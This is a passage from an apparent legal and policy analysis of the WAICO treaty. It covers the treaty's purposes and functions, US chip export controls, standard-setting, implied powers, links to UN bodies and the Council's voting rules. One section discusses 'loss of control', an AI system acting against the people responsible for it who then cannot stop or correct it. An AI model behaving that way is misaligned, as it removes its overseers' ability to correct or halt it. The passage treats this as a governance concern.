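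Neither Magliveras nor SESEC reports any of these four subjects in the Agreement. Both paraphrase, so they could have missed a mention in the preamble. Magliveras, at least, would probably have noticed a substantial clause on human rights, because he discusses the Council of Europe's convention, whose title includes human rights and democracy, and cites a UN resolution on human rights in digital technology.

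China's own statements cover more of this ground than the reported treaty:

| Subject | Article 2, as reported | China's 2023 initiative | Xi's speech, July 2026 | OECD Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | absent | "rights and interests of humanity" | absent | yes |
| Privacy | absent | yes | absent | yes |
| Democracy | absent | in a list of humanity's common values | absent | "democratic values" |
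| Human control | absent | yes | yes, with "loss of control" | human oversight, and a way to override a system |

Privacy is the most surprising gap. China has had a detailed law on personal data since 2021, and the 2023 initiative opposes stealing and leaking personal information, so Beijing could easily have accepted a clause on privacy. The drafters may have left it to national law because members' rules differ so much, or they may have wanted a text short enough for 29 governments to sign quickly. WAICO could still work on privacy as one of the "risks, challenges and impacts" in the fourth purpose.

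### An open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment

This wording closely resembles a stock phrase used by Chinese officials. When another government restricts Huawei's network equipment or the video app TikTok, they call on it to provide a "fair, just and non-discriminatory business environment" for Chinese companies. China's July 2024 UN resolution, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus with US support, contains a similar call. Article 2 refers instead to an environment for the development of AI, which is broader because development also needs chips, data, research and skilled people.

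"Non-discriminatory" could apply to at least three kinds of treatment. The first is how countries treat foreign sellers, as when Australia banned the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, citing security. The second is how countries treat foreign buyers, as when they sell advanced chips to some and refuse others. The third is how AI systems treat people, as with the bank's software. China's 2023 initiative covers the second and third in different passages. One opposes using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to cut off the AI supply chain, and the other warns against bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender in data and algorithms.

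Article 2 uses non-discrimination to describe an environment, so the readings about supply and markets fit better than the one about biased software. The term has a precise meaning in trade law. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally offer all other members the terms it offers its most favoured partner, and must treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones. The reported text of Article 2 does not adopt those rules, so a WAICO member that felt shut out of a market could cite the principle but would have no standard for measuring the harm.

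### The dispute over chips

Companies train and run large AI models on specialized chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones. Since October 2022 the United States has required licences to export the most advanced of these chips to China. A year later it extended the requirement to dozens of other countries. It reviewed applications to sell to Kazakhstan, Laos or Oman with a presumption of approval, and those for China, Myanmar or Venezuela with a presumption of denial. All six countries have signed the Agreement. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world, including Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. The Trump administration dropped it in May.

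Exceptions have also depended on politics. In 2026 the United States relaxed its curbs for the United Arab Emirates after the country supported it in the Iran conflict, according to a headline accompanying MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*.

Xi's keynote on 17 July is the best evidence that the drafters had such controls in mind. Xi was attending the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. In the press, *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) emphasized his call for cooperation, while *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026) described an attempt to challenge US dominance. Xi did not mention chips, and referred to the United States only as the place where scholars coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1956. But he called on countries to "jointly oppose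 overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and to stop placing one country's security above that of others. Later he warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI".

The United States answers that the chips have military uses. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025, treats denying adversaries advanced computing power as a national security matter and proposes selling complete American AI systems to allies and partners. DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment January to March 2026* (2026) reports that the United States rejects the UN's process on AI and relies on this plan and on Pax Silica, an initiative it launched in December 2025 to secure supply chains for chips and AI. Pax Silica had 25 member states by August 2026, and Kleinwächter notes that commentators see WAICO as China's response to it. In PolicyCN's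 *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a Chinese research institute similarly contrasts an open, development-minded approach with an American one that relies on export controls and exclusive groups.

The word "overstretching" implies that some security restrictions are legitimate, so the disagreement is about how far they should go. The WTO's rules have an exception for essential security interests. When China challenged the chip controls at the WTO in December 2022, the United States replied that national security was not for the WTO to judge. The accounts of Article 2 mention neither a security exception nor a procedure for deciding whether a security claim is sincere.

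The American argument for limiting chip sales is strongest for China, which has both a large military and the engineers to use the chips. But President Trump weakened that argument in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. That decision is hard to explain if the chip is too dangerous to sell. For a country like Kenya, the argument rests on the risk that someone will resell the chips or rent them to a Chinese company. That risk is real, but a Kenyan researcher who can't get enough computing power has good reason to see the limits as discriminatory.

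Article 2 cannot oblige the United States to change anything, because a treaty does not bind a state that has not joined it. The clause does give members a basis for criticizing the controls together in WAICO's name.

It would also give them a basis for criticizing China, which drafted Article 2, if Beijing imposed controls of its own. In July 2026 Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, noted reports that Beijing might restrict access to Chinese open-source models, but could not tell whether the motive was safety or concern about leaking know-how.

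### Bridging the AI divide

Only the third purpose includes a method, "promoting greater accessibility". Here the drafters more likely meant the ability to reach or obtain something (可及性) than access for people with disabilities (无障碍, "barrier-free"), although "accessibility" often has the second meaning in UN documents. SESEC's account supports the first reading because it refers to developing countries benefiting equally from AI.

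The phrase "technologies and services" covers two different kinds of access. A hospital in Zambia that pays a foreign company to analyse X-rays over the internet has a service. If its own engineers can install a model on local machines, retrain it on local patients' data and repair it, the hospital has the technology. Both narrow the divide, but the service can end if the supplier raises the price or a government orders the supplier to stop. Kleinwächter reads WAICO's aim as helping developing countries build *independent* AI infrastructure, which would require the technology. The wording Magliveras reports does not require that, so an organization that only arranged cheap subscriptions to Chinese models could claim to be fulfilling it.

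Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks something like this is part of the plan. In DigiChina's forum, she describes China's free models as a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and WAICO as one route to it. She also thinks the offer is more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology bodies, because developing countries cannot afford the best American models and are tired of following rules they did not make. The offer can appeal to these countries and still make them dependent. A free model that users can copy and modify creates less dependence than a subscription, but they may still come to rely on the supplier for updates, chips and engineers.

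Article 2, as reported, also sets no target or date. By contrast, the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, agreed by governments in 2015, called for affordable internet access in the least developed countries by 2020, a target the world clearly missed. To measure progress, WAICO's members would first have to choose what to count, such as computing power per person, the number of trained engineers, or the share of people who can use an AI system in their own language. A member could improve on one measure while falling behind on the others.

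### Safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI

Most of this wording is American. "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" was in the title of President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, and the United States brought it to the UN for the March 2024 resolution. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The treaty, which China drafted, uses the same phrase with "ethical" added.

The Chinese equivalent of "secure" may be slightly weaker. UN translators rendered "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the March 2024 draft as 安全、可靠和值得信赖. The first word can mean both "safe" and "secure", and the second usually means "reliable". A reliable system consistently does what its users expect, but it may still be easy to break into. If the Agreement's Chinese text uses the same three words, "secure" would correspond to 可靠, and protection against attackers would depend on reading 安全 to include security.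 The summary by RCC, the post-Soviet communications body, omits "secure" and uses "safe, ethical, and trustworthy".

"Ethical" is the least definite of the four adjectives, because the reported text does not refer to any code of ethics. UNESCO's members, including China, adopted one for AI by acclamation in 2021. It opposes using AI for mass surveillance and for social scoring, the practice of rating citizens by their behaviour. A reference to it would have given the word a specific meaning that some signatories might not have wanted.

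Members would serve this purpose if they told each other about accidents with AI systems, or tested a model together before their health ministries bought it. WAICO would fail to serve it if it recommended a product after a member had warned that the product leaked patients' data. In less clear cases, much depends on which risks the Council chooses to study.

The most serious candidate is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Chinese leaders raised human control at both main moments in WAICO's public history. Li Qiang insisted on it in his speech proposing the organization, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* (2025). A year later, Xi called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control",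 and for constant improvement of measures "to forestall loss of control".

Arcesati cautions against reading too much into this. "Controllable" (可控) is an old term in Chinese AI policy, and it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. But the explicit mention of loss of control (失控) was Xi's first known use of the term for AI specifically. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may reflect concern about flaws in the design of models. Still, Arcesati thinks it is unclear whether Chinese leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry that a very capable system might pursue goals its developers never intended. In the same forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group sees a meaningful shift now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier. But Lu notes that China still imposes only modest requirements on the underlying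 models and concentrates on their applications.

Loss of control is an "AI risk" in the ordinary sense of the words, so the fourth purpose allows but does not require WAICO to work on it. The risk was already known when the states signed. On 20 July, four days after the signing, 1,384 employees of leading AI companies in the United States published a statement warning that AI could develop faster than people's ability to understand or control it, as DENIC reports. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI work.

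Such an effort would need the companies, but "collectively" in the fourth purpose seems to mean only governments. China's 2023 initiative welcomed companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individual citizens into AI governance. But according to Kleinwächter, the treaty gives non-state representatives no role, so the engineers who first see a dangerous failure would have no right to report it to WAICO.

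### Access and risk

Risk comes last of the four purposes, and critics can point to other signs that it matters less to WAICO than development. The three priorities SESEC lists for the organization are building capacity, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN's work on development and fair governance. None is about preventing harm. The Chair's Statement, which BRICS Africa Channel published, also begins its description of WAICO's role with the AI divide and the development of the Global South.

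The order of the purposes in Article 2 is, by itself, weak evidence of priorities. Purposes in a list have equal legal weight unless the treaty ranks them, and Magliveras reports no ranking. Xi's speech also had four parts, with risk second and capacity building fourth. Lu treats the prominence of risk in the speech as a sign of changing priorities, and anyone who accepts that inference should also give some weight to the order in Article 2. SESEC's priorities are better evidence because they indicate where staff and money are likely to go.

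WAICO's supporters reply that access is itself a question of justice. On this view, a country without AI is already being harmed, as its companies lose business and its patients go without tools that others have. In its submission to the UN, as PolicyCN summarizes it, China calls development a fundamental human right in the digital era and objects to a few developed countries dictating the rules. The General Assembly had already declared a right to development in 1986, with only the United States voting against. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, expects China's promise of protection from exclusion to carry weight in countries without leading AI companies, which she points out is most of the world.

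Costigan also doubts that Beijing would put equality ahead of its own politics. Taiwan is developing a language model from its own government data and minority languages to depend less on Chinese technology, and she finds it hard to imagine China supporting that. Her objection challenges China's sincerity more than the argument for access, which would be just as good if another country made it.

Access can also reduce risk. A health ministry with no AI engineers can't test the system it is buying, so it has to rely on the seller's claims. Training engineers for the ministry would serve both accessibility and safety, the third and fourth purposes, which is the strongest reason not to treat the two as conflicting.

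Openness and safety can conflict, however, in the case of the most capable open models. During the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model without asking its maker, which is what the third purpose is meant to encourage. But Moonshot also cannot recall a copy if someone uses it to plan cyberattacks. Schaefer observes that the danger of releasing open models grows with their power, and expects China to respond with more testing before release and stricter rules on what its companies may publish. If WAICO's members had to decide whether to encourage the release of an even more powerful model, they would find reasons for and against it in Article 2, but no way to rank them.

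## What WAICO may do: the functions in Article 3

Article 3 lists six functions that WAICO may perform in pursuit of its purposes, and it limits all six to civilian AI. Magliveras points out that Article 2 contains no such limit. The purpose of collectively addressing AI's risks is therefore narrower than it looks. For example, a government worried about drones that choose their own targets cannot take the problem to WAICO.

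### Civilian AI only

Other international bodies have similar limits. The Council of Europe's convention on AI leaves out national defence, and the United Nations' July 2025 draft *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* restricts the UN's two new AI bodies to "the non-military domain". Leaving weapons out makes agreement easier. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014 and still had no treaty at the end of 2025.

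Those talks continue outside WAICO. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the talks expanded from Geneva to New York in 2025, the UN secretary-general published a first report on military AI that year, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026 on military AI's implications for peace and security. China also deals with the United States directly. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

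The word "civilian" still covers much that critics of AI worry about. Police forces are usually civilian bodies, so WAICO could help a member's police buy face-recognition software. It is less clear whether intelligence agencies count as civilian. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, but Magliveras reports no national security exception in Article 3, so a member could argue that a civilian spy agency falls within WAICO's scope.

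Much civilian AI also has military uses. Software that steers a crop-spraying drone when it loses its satellite signal could steer an armed drone after an enemy jams the signal. If WAICO's members developed such software together, it would be available to Russia, a founding member that has used drones heavily in its war against Ukraine.

The International Atomic Energy Agency has faced this problem since the 1950s, because a reactor programme can help a country build a bomb. Its statute requires it to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its assistance for a military purpose, and allows it to send inspectors. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC reports anything comparable in the Agreement. The civilian limit therefore restricts which projects WAICO takes on but does little to restrict how members use the results.

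### The six functions

WAICO may build a platform to match supply and demand among its members. Tanzania's agriculture ministry, for instance, could post a request for a phone app that recognizes cassava diseases from photographs and works in Swahili. WAICO would pass the request to developers in other member states and help the ministry compare their offers.

Taken literally, "among Member States" excludes sellers from the United States, India and the EU. China is the only member whose companies build models close to the best in the world, so many matches would probably involve a Chinese supplier. Members could still buy elsewhere. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a Xinhua report based on unnamed sources, says that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties.

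WAICO may also enhance cooperation on capacity building, the part of its work that China emphasizes most. When China ratified the Agreement, a foreign ministry spokesman said the organization would focus on capacity building and practical cooperation for the Global South, 曹 and 孙 report. For example, WAICO could run a course that teaches officials from Laos and Kyrgyzstan to test a chatbot before their governments buy it. Because the function is to enhance cooperation, WAICO could instead find the officials places at a university in Malaysia or Brazil.

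The most contested function is to "align and coordinate" AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The same clause covers building policy consensus, sharing best practices and promoting interoperability, meaning that systems from different makers can work together. For example, since September 2025 China has required AI-generated pictures to carry a visible label and another in the file's hidden data, while Adobe, Microsoft and other Western companies use a format called Content Credentials. WAICO's members could agree on a way for phones to read both China's labels and Content Credentials.

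Under the science and technology function, WAICO may strengthen joint work and encourage members to develop an open-source ecosystem. For example, Kenya and Tanzania could record Swahili speech, researchers in several countries could train a model on it, and WAICO could publish the result for anyone to use. For an ecosystem, developers also need the training data, tools for adapting the model, and someone to fix the faults they find. Many of the models companies call open come without their training data, so a Kenyan team can adapt one but can't check what it learned from.

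The last two functions concern other institutions. WAICO may promote global AI governance and convergence with "the process within the U.N. framework", for example by preparing a joint paper for UN talks. It may also cooperate with other international organizations. For example, it could agree with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, to share methods of testing AI systems.

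### What changed after July 2025

Most of these functions were in the proposal from the start. In July 2025 Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* described a body that would offer training, research partnerships and shared open-source models, and set standards on safety, ethics and interoperability. Pandaily reported that Beijing saw the organization as a "useful supplement" to the UN, with each member able to develop AI in line with its own circumstances.

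The clearest difference is that Outlook Business wrote of *setting* global standards, while Article 3 refers to aligning them. China may not have retreated, because its leaders were already using the softer wording. At the Politburo study session in April 2025, three months before Li Qiang's proposal, Xi called for countries to strengthen the alignment and coordination (对接协调) of their "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards". The function in Article 3 lists the same three items in the same order. Xi's goal was the early formation of a global governance framework and standards with broad consensus. Magliveras reports only the building of "policy consensus", which is less ambitious.

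Standards were then nearly absent from official accounts of what WAICO would do first. 孙 and 周 report the same three priorities as SESEC, which do not include standards. Their description of the matching work mentions dialogue, policy consensus and best practices, which all come from or resemble the clause on standards, but it leaves out standards and governance rules. By contrast, RCC, the post-Soviet communications body, had two days earlier listed harmonizing technical standards first among WAICO's main functions.

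RCC's "harmonizing" is also stronger than "align". Countries that harmonize their standards usually end up with the same one, rather than keeping their own and making sure that products can meet both, as they may when they align them. Magliveras's wording is closer to Xi's formula, so it is probably closer to the treaty.

### Tasks and legal powers

Whether WAICO could impose a standard on a member depends on its powers, its legal means of carrying out its functions. The World Health Organization's constitution separates powers from functions. The functions include developing standards for food and medicines. Other articles give the health assembly, in which all members sit, the power to adopt regulations on a few subjects such as quarantine. The regulations bind every member that does not opt out within a set period. The United States used this right in July 2025 to reject amendments to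 the rules on health emergencies.

Magliveras describes no power in the Agreement to make binding rules. An article he doesn't discuss could contain one, but that is unlikely, because he takes a particular interest in whether WAICO could make such rules and would probably have mentioned it. Without an express power, WAICO would need an implied one.

The leading authority on implied powers is the International Court of Justice's 1949 opinion on reparation for injuries suffered in the service of the United Nations. In September 1948, gunmen from a Zionist militant group killed the UN's mediator in Palestine, Folke Bernadotte, in Jerusalem. The UN Charter did not mention a right to claim compensation from a state for such a killing, so the General Assembly asked the court whether the UN had one anyway.

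The court found that it did. Its members had given it tasks that it could perform only if it was a legal person separate from them. The court held that the UN also had any powers "essential to the performance of its duties", even if the Charter did not list them. The UN sends its staff into dangerous places, and they could not work independently if they had to depend on their own governments for protection. The UN could therefore claim for the harm to its agent as well as for its own losses. Four of the fifteen judges disagreed about the claim for the agent. One of them, Green Hackworth of the United States, argued that an implied power must be necessary to exercise a power the Charter expressly grants, and that the UN's general purposes were not enough.

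WAICO could use the majority's reasoning if, for example, a member's soldiers injured one of its instructors. The reasoning would also support routine powers that the treaty might not spell out, such as the power to sign an agreement with the ITU.

The court explained the limits in its 1996 opinion refusing, by eleven votes to three, to answer the WHO's question about whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful. States give each organization powers to promote particular common interests, and those interests limit what it may do. Lawyers call this the principle of speciality. Doctors would have to treat the same burns and radiation sickness either way, so the WHO could do its work without knowing the answer. The court answered a similar question from the General Assembly the same day, because the Assembly's field is much wider.

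The same objection would apply to a WAICO debate on the legality of autonomous weapons. Such weapons can kill civilians and damage civilian networks, but those effects would not make their legality a question of civilian AI. WAICO would be in a weaker position than the WHO was because its treaty has an express limit.

### Can WAICO make binding rules?

Magliveras suggests that WAICO might produce "hard law", meaning rules that states must legally follow. He thinks these could be binding principles and guidelines, with "no need for a treaty". He raises this possibility mainly to show how much influence WAICO could then have at the UN, and he does not identify a clause that would permit it.

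The case for an implied power is strongest where one country's failure can harm all the others. If one member allows a company to release an open model that helps people make a biological weapon, strict rules in the other 37 will not protect them. A common rule would be of little use unless it bound everyone. Supporters could also cite the International Court of Justice's 1962 presumption that an organization acts within its powers, since Article 2 includes addressing risks collectively.

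But that presumption comes from a case about how the UN spent its own money, and the Charter expressly required members to pay their share. An order to change national law would go much further. It is also hard to show that WAICO needs such a power to align standards, since other organizations align them without one. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cannot order anyone to use its standards, yet shipping containers fit ships, cranes and lorries around the world because companies found it worthwhile to adopt the ISO sizes.

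The Chinese wording, if it follows Xi's formula, also suggests that this function is not a power to legislate. The verb 对接 means to connect or dock, as two spacecraft do while each keeps its own design. 孙 and 周 use the same word for the platform that matches supply with demand (供需对接). That function clearly doesn't include a power to order Zambia to buy something, so it would be odd to read the same verb a few lines later as a power to legislate.

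On the available evidence, "align" and "coordinate" do not let WAICO bind its members. It could recommend a standard, publish it and help members to apply it. Magliveras is right that rules can be binding without a document called a treaty, but only if the states concerned consent. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to make one. If WAICO's members signed a set of AI guidelines and clearly undertook to follow them, they could be bound in the same way. A member that refused to sign would not be bound, even if the Council had approved the text by a large majority.

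Recommendations can also have practical force. WAICO might limit the matching platform to products that meet its recommended safety standard, or make the standard a condition of joining a project. A small country that wanted to join would then have to accept the standard, even though the treaty does not require it to.

Trade law could also give WAICO's standards some legal weight, even in countries that never joined. Under a World Trade Organization agreement on technical barriers, governments that regulate a product should normally base their rules on relevant international standards. WAICO's standards might well not qualify. In a 2012 dispute between Mexico and the United States over labels on tuna, the WTO's appeal judges required an international standards body to be open to all WTO members, and did not accept one that new states could join only by invitation. WAICO is open to all states,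 but its Council must approve each application. The WTO agreement also covers only goods, not services, so it applies more easily to a medical scanner with built-in AI than to an online chatbot.

### Would the standards be Chinese?

SESEC worries that members will end up with Chinese-led standards, which could happen even if WAICO has no power to bind them. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and wonders how WAICO will balance building those capabilities with setting governance standards. A ministry that is still training its first AI engineers will struggle to find the weak points in a 100-page draft standard. China has the engineers, the companies and many existing standards to offer.

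The Financial Times reported in 2019 that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were already proposing facial-recognition standards at the ITU. Many governments in Africa and Asia adopt ITU standards as policy because they lack the resources to write their own. American and European engineers can object to proposals at the ITU, but they would have no place at WAICO unless the Council admits their governments as observers.

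Some standards would commit a member to more political content than others. A format for exchanging medical images has little, and it hardly matters who wrote it, but a test for chatbots can have much more. In February 2024 a Chinese standards committee published safety requirements for generative AI services. Providers must prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The risks include ethnic discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, but the first group on the list is content that violates "core socialist values".

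A WAICO member could borrow the method and write its own questions. If Brazil, for example, adopted the whole document, it would be testing chatbots for conformity with the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party. Brazil would have good grounds to refuse, because China lists respect for sovereignty and for different social systems among WAICO's principles.

Chinese officials do not seem to have answered the worry about standards directly. The closest answer is in the report by 孙 and 周, who write that WAICO is a platform for exchange and cooperation and that joining it will not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" (不必要的约束和限制) on any country's development of AI. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for constraints that somebody considers necessary, though it may be only diplomatic padding.

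Even without that word, the assurance is about compulsion, so it would not help a country that adopted a Chinese standard because no other was ready, or because the model it downloaded came with one. A more convincing answer would be a procedure in which engineers from several members draft each standard, non-members can comment, and countries that lack experts get money to hire some. WAICO's Council could set this up through its working groups. China would lose some influence, but other countries would find the resulting standards easier to accept.

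### The UN's panel and dialogue

WAICO is supposed to converge with a UN process that centres on two bodies. Governments decided to create both in September 2024, and the General Assembly set their terms on 26 August 2025 in Resolution 79/325.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. They review existing research and report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments which policies to choose. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In the summary of its preliminary report, from July 2026, the panel promises to assess the evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. It considers AI's potential benefits enormous and expects that careful use could advance health science and the UN's development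 goals.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other interested groups. It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York in 2027. Its agenda includes capacity building, open-source AI and the interoperability of national approaches, which are also among WAICO's functions. The agenda also covers human rights and human oversight of AI, which do not appear in the reported text of Article 3.

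Neither UN body can make binding rules. Magliveras concludes that the UN's initiatives cannot lead to binding law, and notes that nobody there is discussing a treaty to regulate AI. He sees this gap as the reason WAICO could matter. He argues that if the panel were asked to draft a legal instrument, WAICO's work would have to be one of the instrument's cornerstones. Such a request is unlikely, because drafting law is a job for governments and the panel's terms confine it to scientific assessment. WAICO's work is more likely to appear in the Dialogue.

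Secretary-General Guterres linked the two efforts at the Shanghai conference. Xinhua reports that he welcomed WAICO and said in the same speech that "every nation needs a seat at the table". All 193 UN members have a seat in the Dialogue, while 38 states had joined WAICO as founding members by November, so his remark supports the UN forum at least as much as it supports WAICO. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the conference that WAICO could become a leading institution shaping the future of global AI, which would be a much larger role than that of a useful supplement to the UN.

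### Carrying a WAICO consensus to the UN

"Convergence" could mean that WAICO adapts its work to what governments agree at the UN, or that its members agree among themselves first and then try to persuade the UN. Arindrajit Basu expected the second in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, which the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published in May 2026, two months before the signing. He argued that China would build a consensus in WAICO and carry it into UN forums. Magliveras cites this argument and adds that the outcome "remains to be seen".

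This would not be improper. The EU's members agree on common positions before UN meetings, and so do African governments and the G77, a group of more than 130 developing countries. WAICO's 38 founding members would bring fewer votes than the G77 does. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that 37 of them cover nearly half of the world's territory and population (about 40 percent is closer for population), but each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so the 38 would be well short of a majority. WAICO itself would have no vote, but the Assembly could let it speak as an observer, as it did in 2018 with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, another organization that China proposed.

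China has not needed WAICO to win support at the UN, where more than 140 countries sponsored its 2024 resolution on AI capacity building. But WAICO could help with preparation. Diplomats who arrive with a text that 38 governments have already discussed have an advantage over those who arrive without a draft, particularly in a negotiation that works by consensus. Many other developing countries would probably support such a text on a subject like training. Support for a text on political content or human rights would be harder to build, since Brazil and Belarus, both WAICO members, disagree about those subjects.

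The first real opportunity comes in 2027, when the Dialogue's co-chairs are to consult governments under Resolution 79/325 on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance, which will feed into the UN's review of its 2024 digital agreement. If Basu is right, several members, not only China, should start to put forward proposals from WAICO's Council in those consultations. WAICO would have to be running by then to prepare them.

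## The Council, the Secretariat and how decisions are made

Article 5 gives WAICO only two organs: a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. Any common position that WAICO takes to the UN in 2027 would therefore have to come from the Council. Many organizations also have a smaller board that supervises the staff between meetings of the full membership. The World Health Organization's board has 34 members. WAICO has no such board, so the Secretariat will work without close supervision for much of the year unless the Council creates one.

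### The Council

All member states sit on the Council. Neither Magliveras nor SESEC mentions permanent seats, vetoes or extra votes for large members.

The Council elects its Chairperson at its annual plenary session "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution". The UN Charter uses almost the same words about the Security Council's ten elected seats, which can be divided among several regions at once. Regions can share a single post only by taking turns, so the phrase suggests that the chair should rotate.

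Rotation by region would favour the smaller groups. SESEC's list of 37 members has 16 Asian states, 13 African, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three European. If the four regions took equal turns, Belarus, Georgia and Serbia would together hold the chair a quarter of the time. "Due regard" requires the Council to consider geography, but not to give each region equal turns, and the Council could elect the same country twice.

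The Council may also create subsidiary bodies under Articles 5(3) and 6(1), which SESEC says can include working groups. Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), an essay on what an ideal WAICO would look like, suggests one such body to test the most advanced AI models and another to pool computing power. A third would be an advisory council in which affected communities, AI developers and governments have an equal voice.

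WAICO's Council could probably set up the advisory council by a simple decision, because giving advice requires no new legal powers. The essay also proposes separate voting rules for the first two bodies, which would be harder to fit into the Agreement. Magliveras reports that under Article 7 decisions are made at the Council's plenary sessions. A working group of eight countries could therefore draft a standard for medical AI, but the full Council would have to adopt it.

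States outside WAICO and intergovernmental organizations can take part as observers if the Council agrees. In most organizations, observers may speak but not vote. Japan, for example, could comment on a draft standard without paying contributions or accepting any obligations. SESEC's description does not include companies among the possible observers, so a company's engineer would need a place in a working group or on a government's delegation.

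### The Secretariat

Much less is public about the Secretariat. Neither SESEC nor Magliveras reports the title of its head, who appoints them or for how long. Article 8 falls between the articles on decisions and finance, so it may contain the answers. If the Agreement has no special procedure, the Council would presumably make the appointment the way it makes any other decision.

The head of a secretariat usually prepares the agenda, proposes the budget and hires the staff. At WAICO, the Secretariat would probably also run the platform that matches members' needs with suppliers. It might have to decide, for instance, whether to rank a Brazilian company's crop-disease app above a Chinese competitor's when the Tanzanian government searches for one.

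The UN Charter protects staff in such positions by forbidding them to take instructions from any government and forbidding governments to influence them. Neither account mentions a similar clause in the Agreement. The Council could put one in its staff regulations, but could remove it more easily than a clause in the treaty.

Two earlier organizations based in China offer precedents for choosing the head. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing has had two presidents, both Chinese. The New Development Bank in Shanghai has had presidents from India and Brazil, and its treaty requires the presidency to rotate among its five founders, Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. If the Agreement has no such rule, the first head is likely to be Chinese, because China proposed WAICO and is giving the most attention to starting it.

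### Preparations and unwritten rules

China began consulting the other signatories the day after the ceremony. According to 第一财经's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026), the foreign ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, met the signatories' representatives in Shanghai on 17 July. They discussed global AI governance, cooperation between industries, and how to build and run WAICO. The Chinese side described its experience with AI, proposed work for the members and heard their suggestions.

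The Council did not yet exist, so this was not one of its sessions. The planning agency's role as co-host suggests that the Chinese government sees WAICO partly as a tool of economic policy.

In August, SESEC described WAICO as "still finalizing its leadership and governance". As of early November, nobody seems to have announced a chair or a head of the Secretariat.

The Council's rules of procedure, which are still to be written, will probably have to settle:

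- how long the Chairperson serves, and whether the same country can serve again;
- who can call an extra session, and how early members must receive the drafts;
- whether a delegate who joins by video counts as present;
- who decides that consensus has failed;
- whether an abstention counts as a vote.

Some of these look like housekeeping, but the last three could change the result of a vote.

### From consensus to a vote

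Under Article 7, the Council needs a quorum of at least two thirds of all members and then tries to reach consensus. If consensus "cannot be reached after every effort has been exhausted", the Council can adopt a draft by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting.

South Centre's *WTO Reform Proposals on Decision Making* (2026) explains that the World Trade Organization has consensus when no member present formally objects, even if some members do not support the decision. Like WAICO, the WTO can vote when consensus fails. If WAICO adopts the same definition of consensus, a member that opposes a draft will not block it by staying silent or being absent.

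Imagine that WAICO has 38 members and 30 of them attend a session. A draft decision would make one company's AI model the default for all WAICO training courses. Brazil objects that this would tie the trainees to a single supplier. The Chairperson suspends the meeting so that delegates can look for a compromise, such as offering a choice of three models, but they find none. In the vote, 18 countries support the original draft, Brazil and eight others oppose it, and three abstain. If abstentions do not count, the draft passes with exactly two thirds of the 27 votes. If they count, it needs 20 of 30 votes and fails.

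The possibility of a vote also affects the earlier search for consensus. Brazil's objection has little force if the other delegates know that Brazil is alone, since they can wait and outvote it. With nine allies instead of eight, Brazil could have stopped the draft, and the draft's supporters would have had a strong reason to offer the choice of models.

The reported wording of Article 7 sets no minimum time for seeking consensus and no test for deciding that it cannot be reached. A Chairperson who could declare consensus impossible after an hour would have considerable power over a small group of objectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a very similar procedure, the chair must postpone a vote for 24 hours and use the time to seek agreement. At the UN conference that wrote the law of the sea treaty, delegates could vote on a matter of substance only after deciding by a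 two-thirds majority that they had exhausted all efforts to agree.

### The numbers

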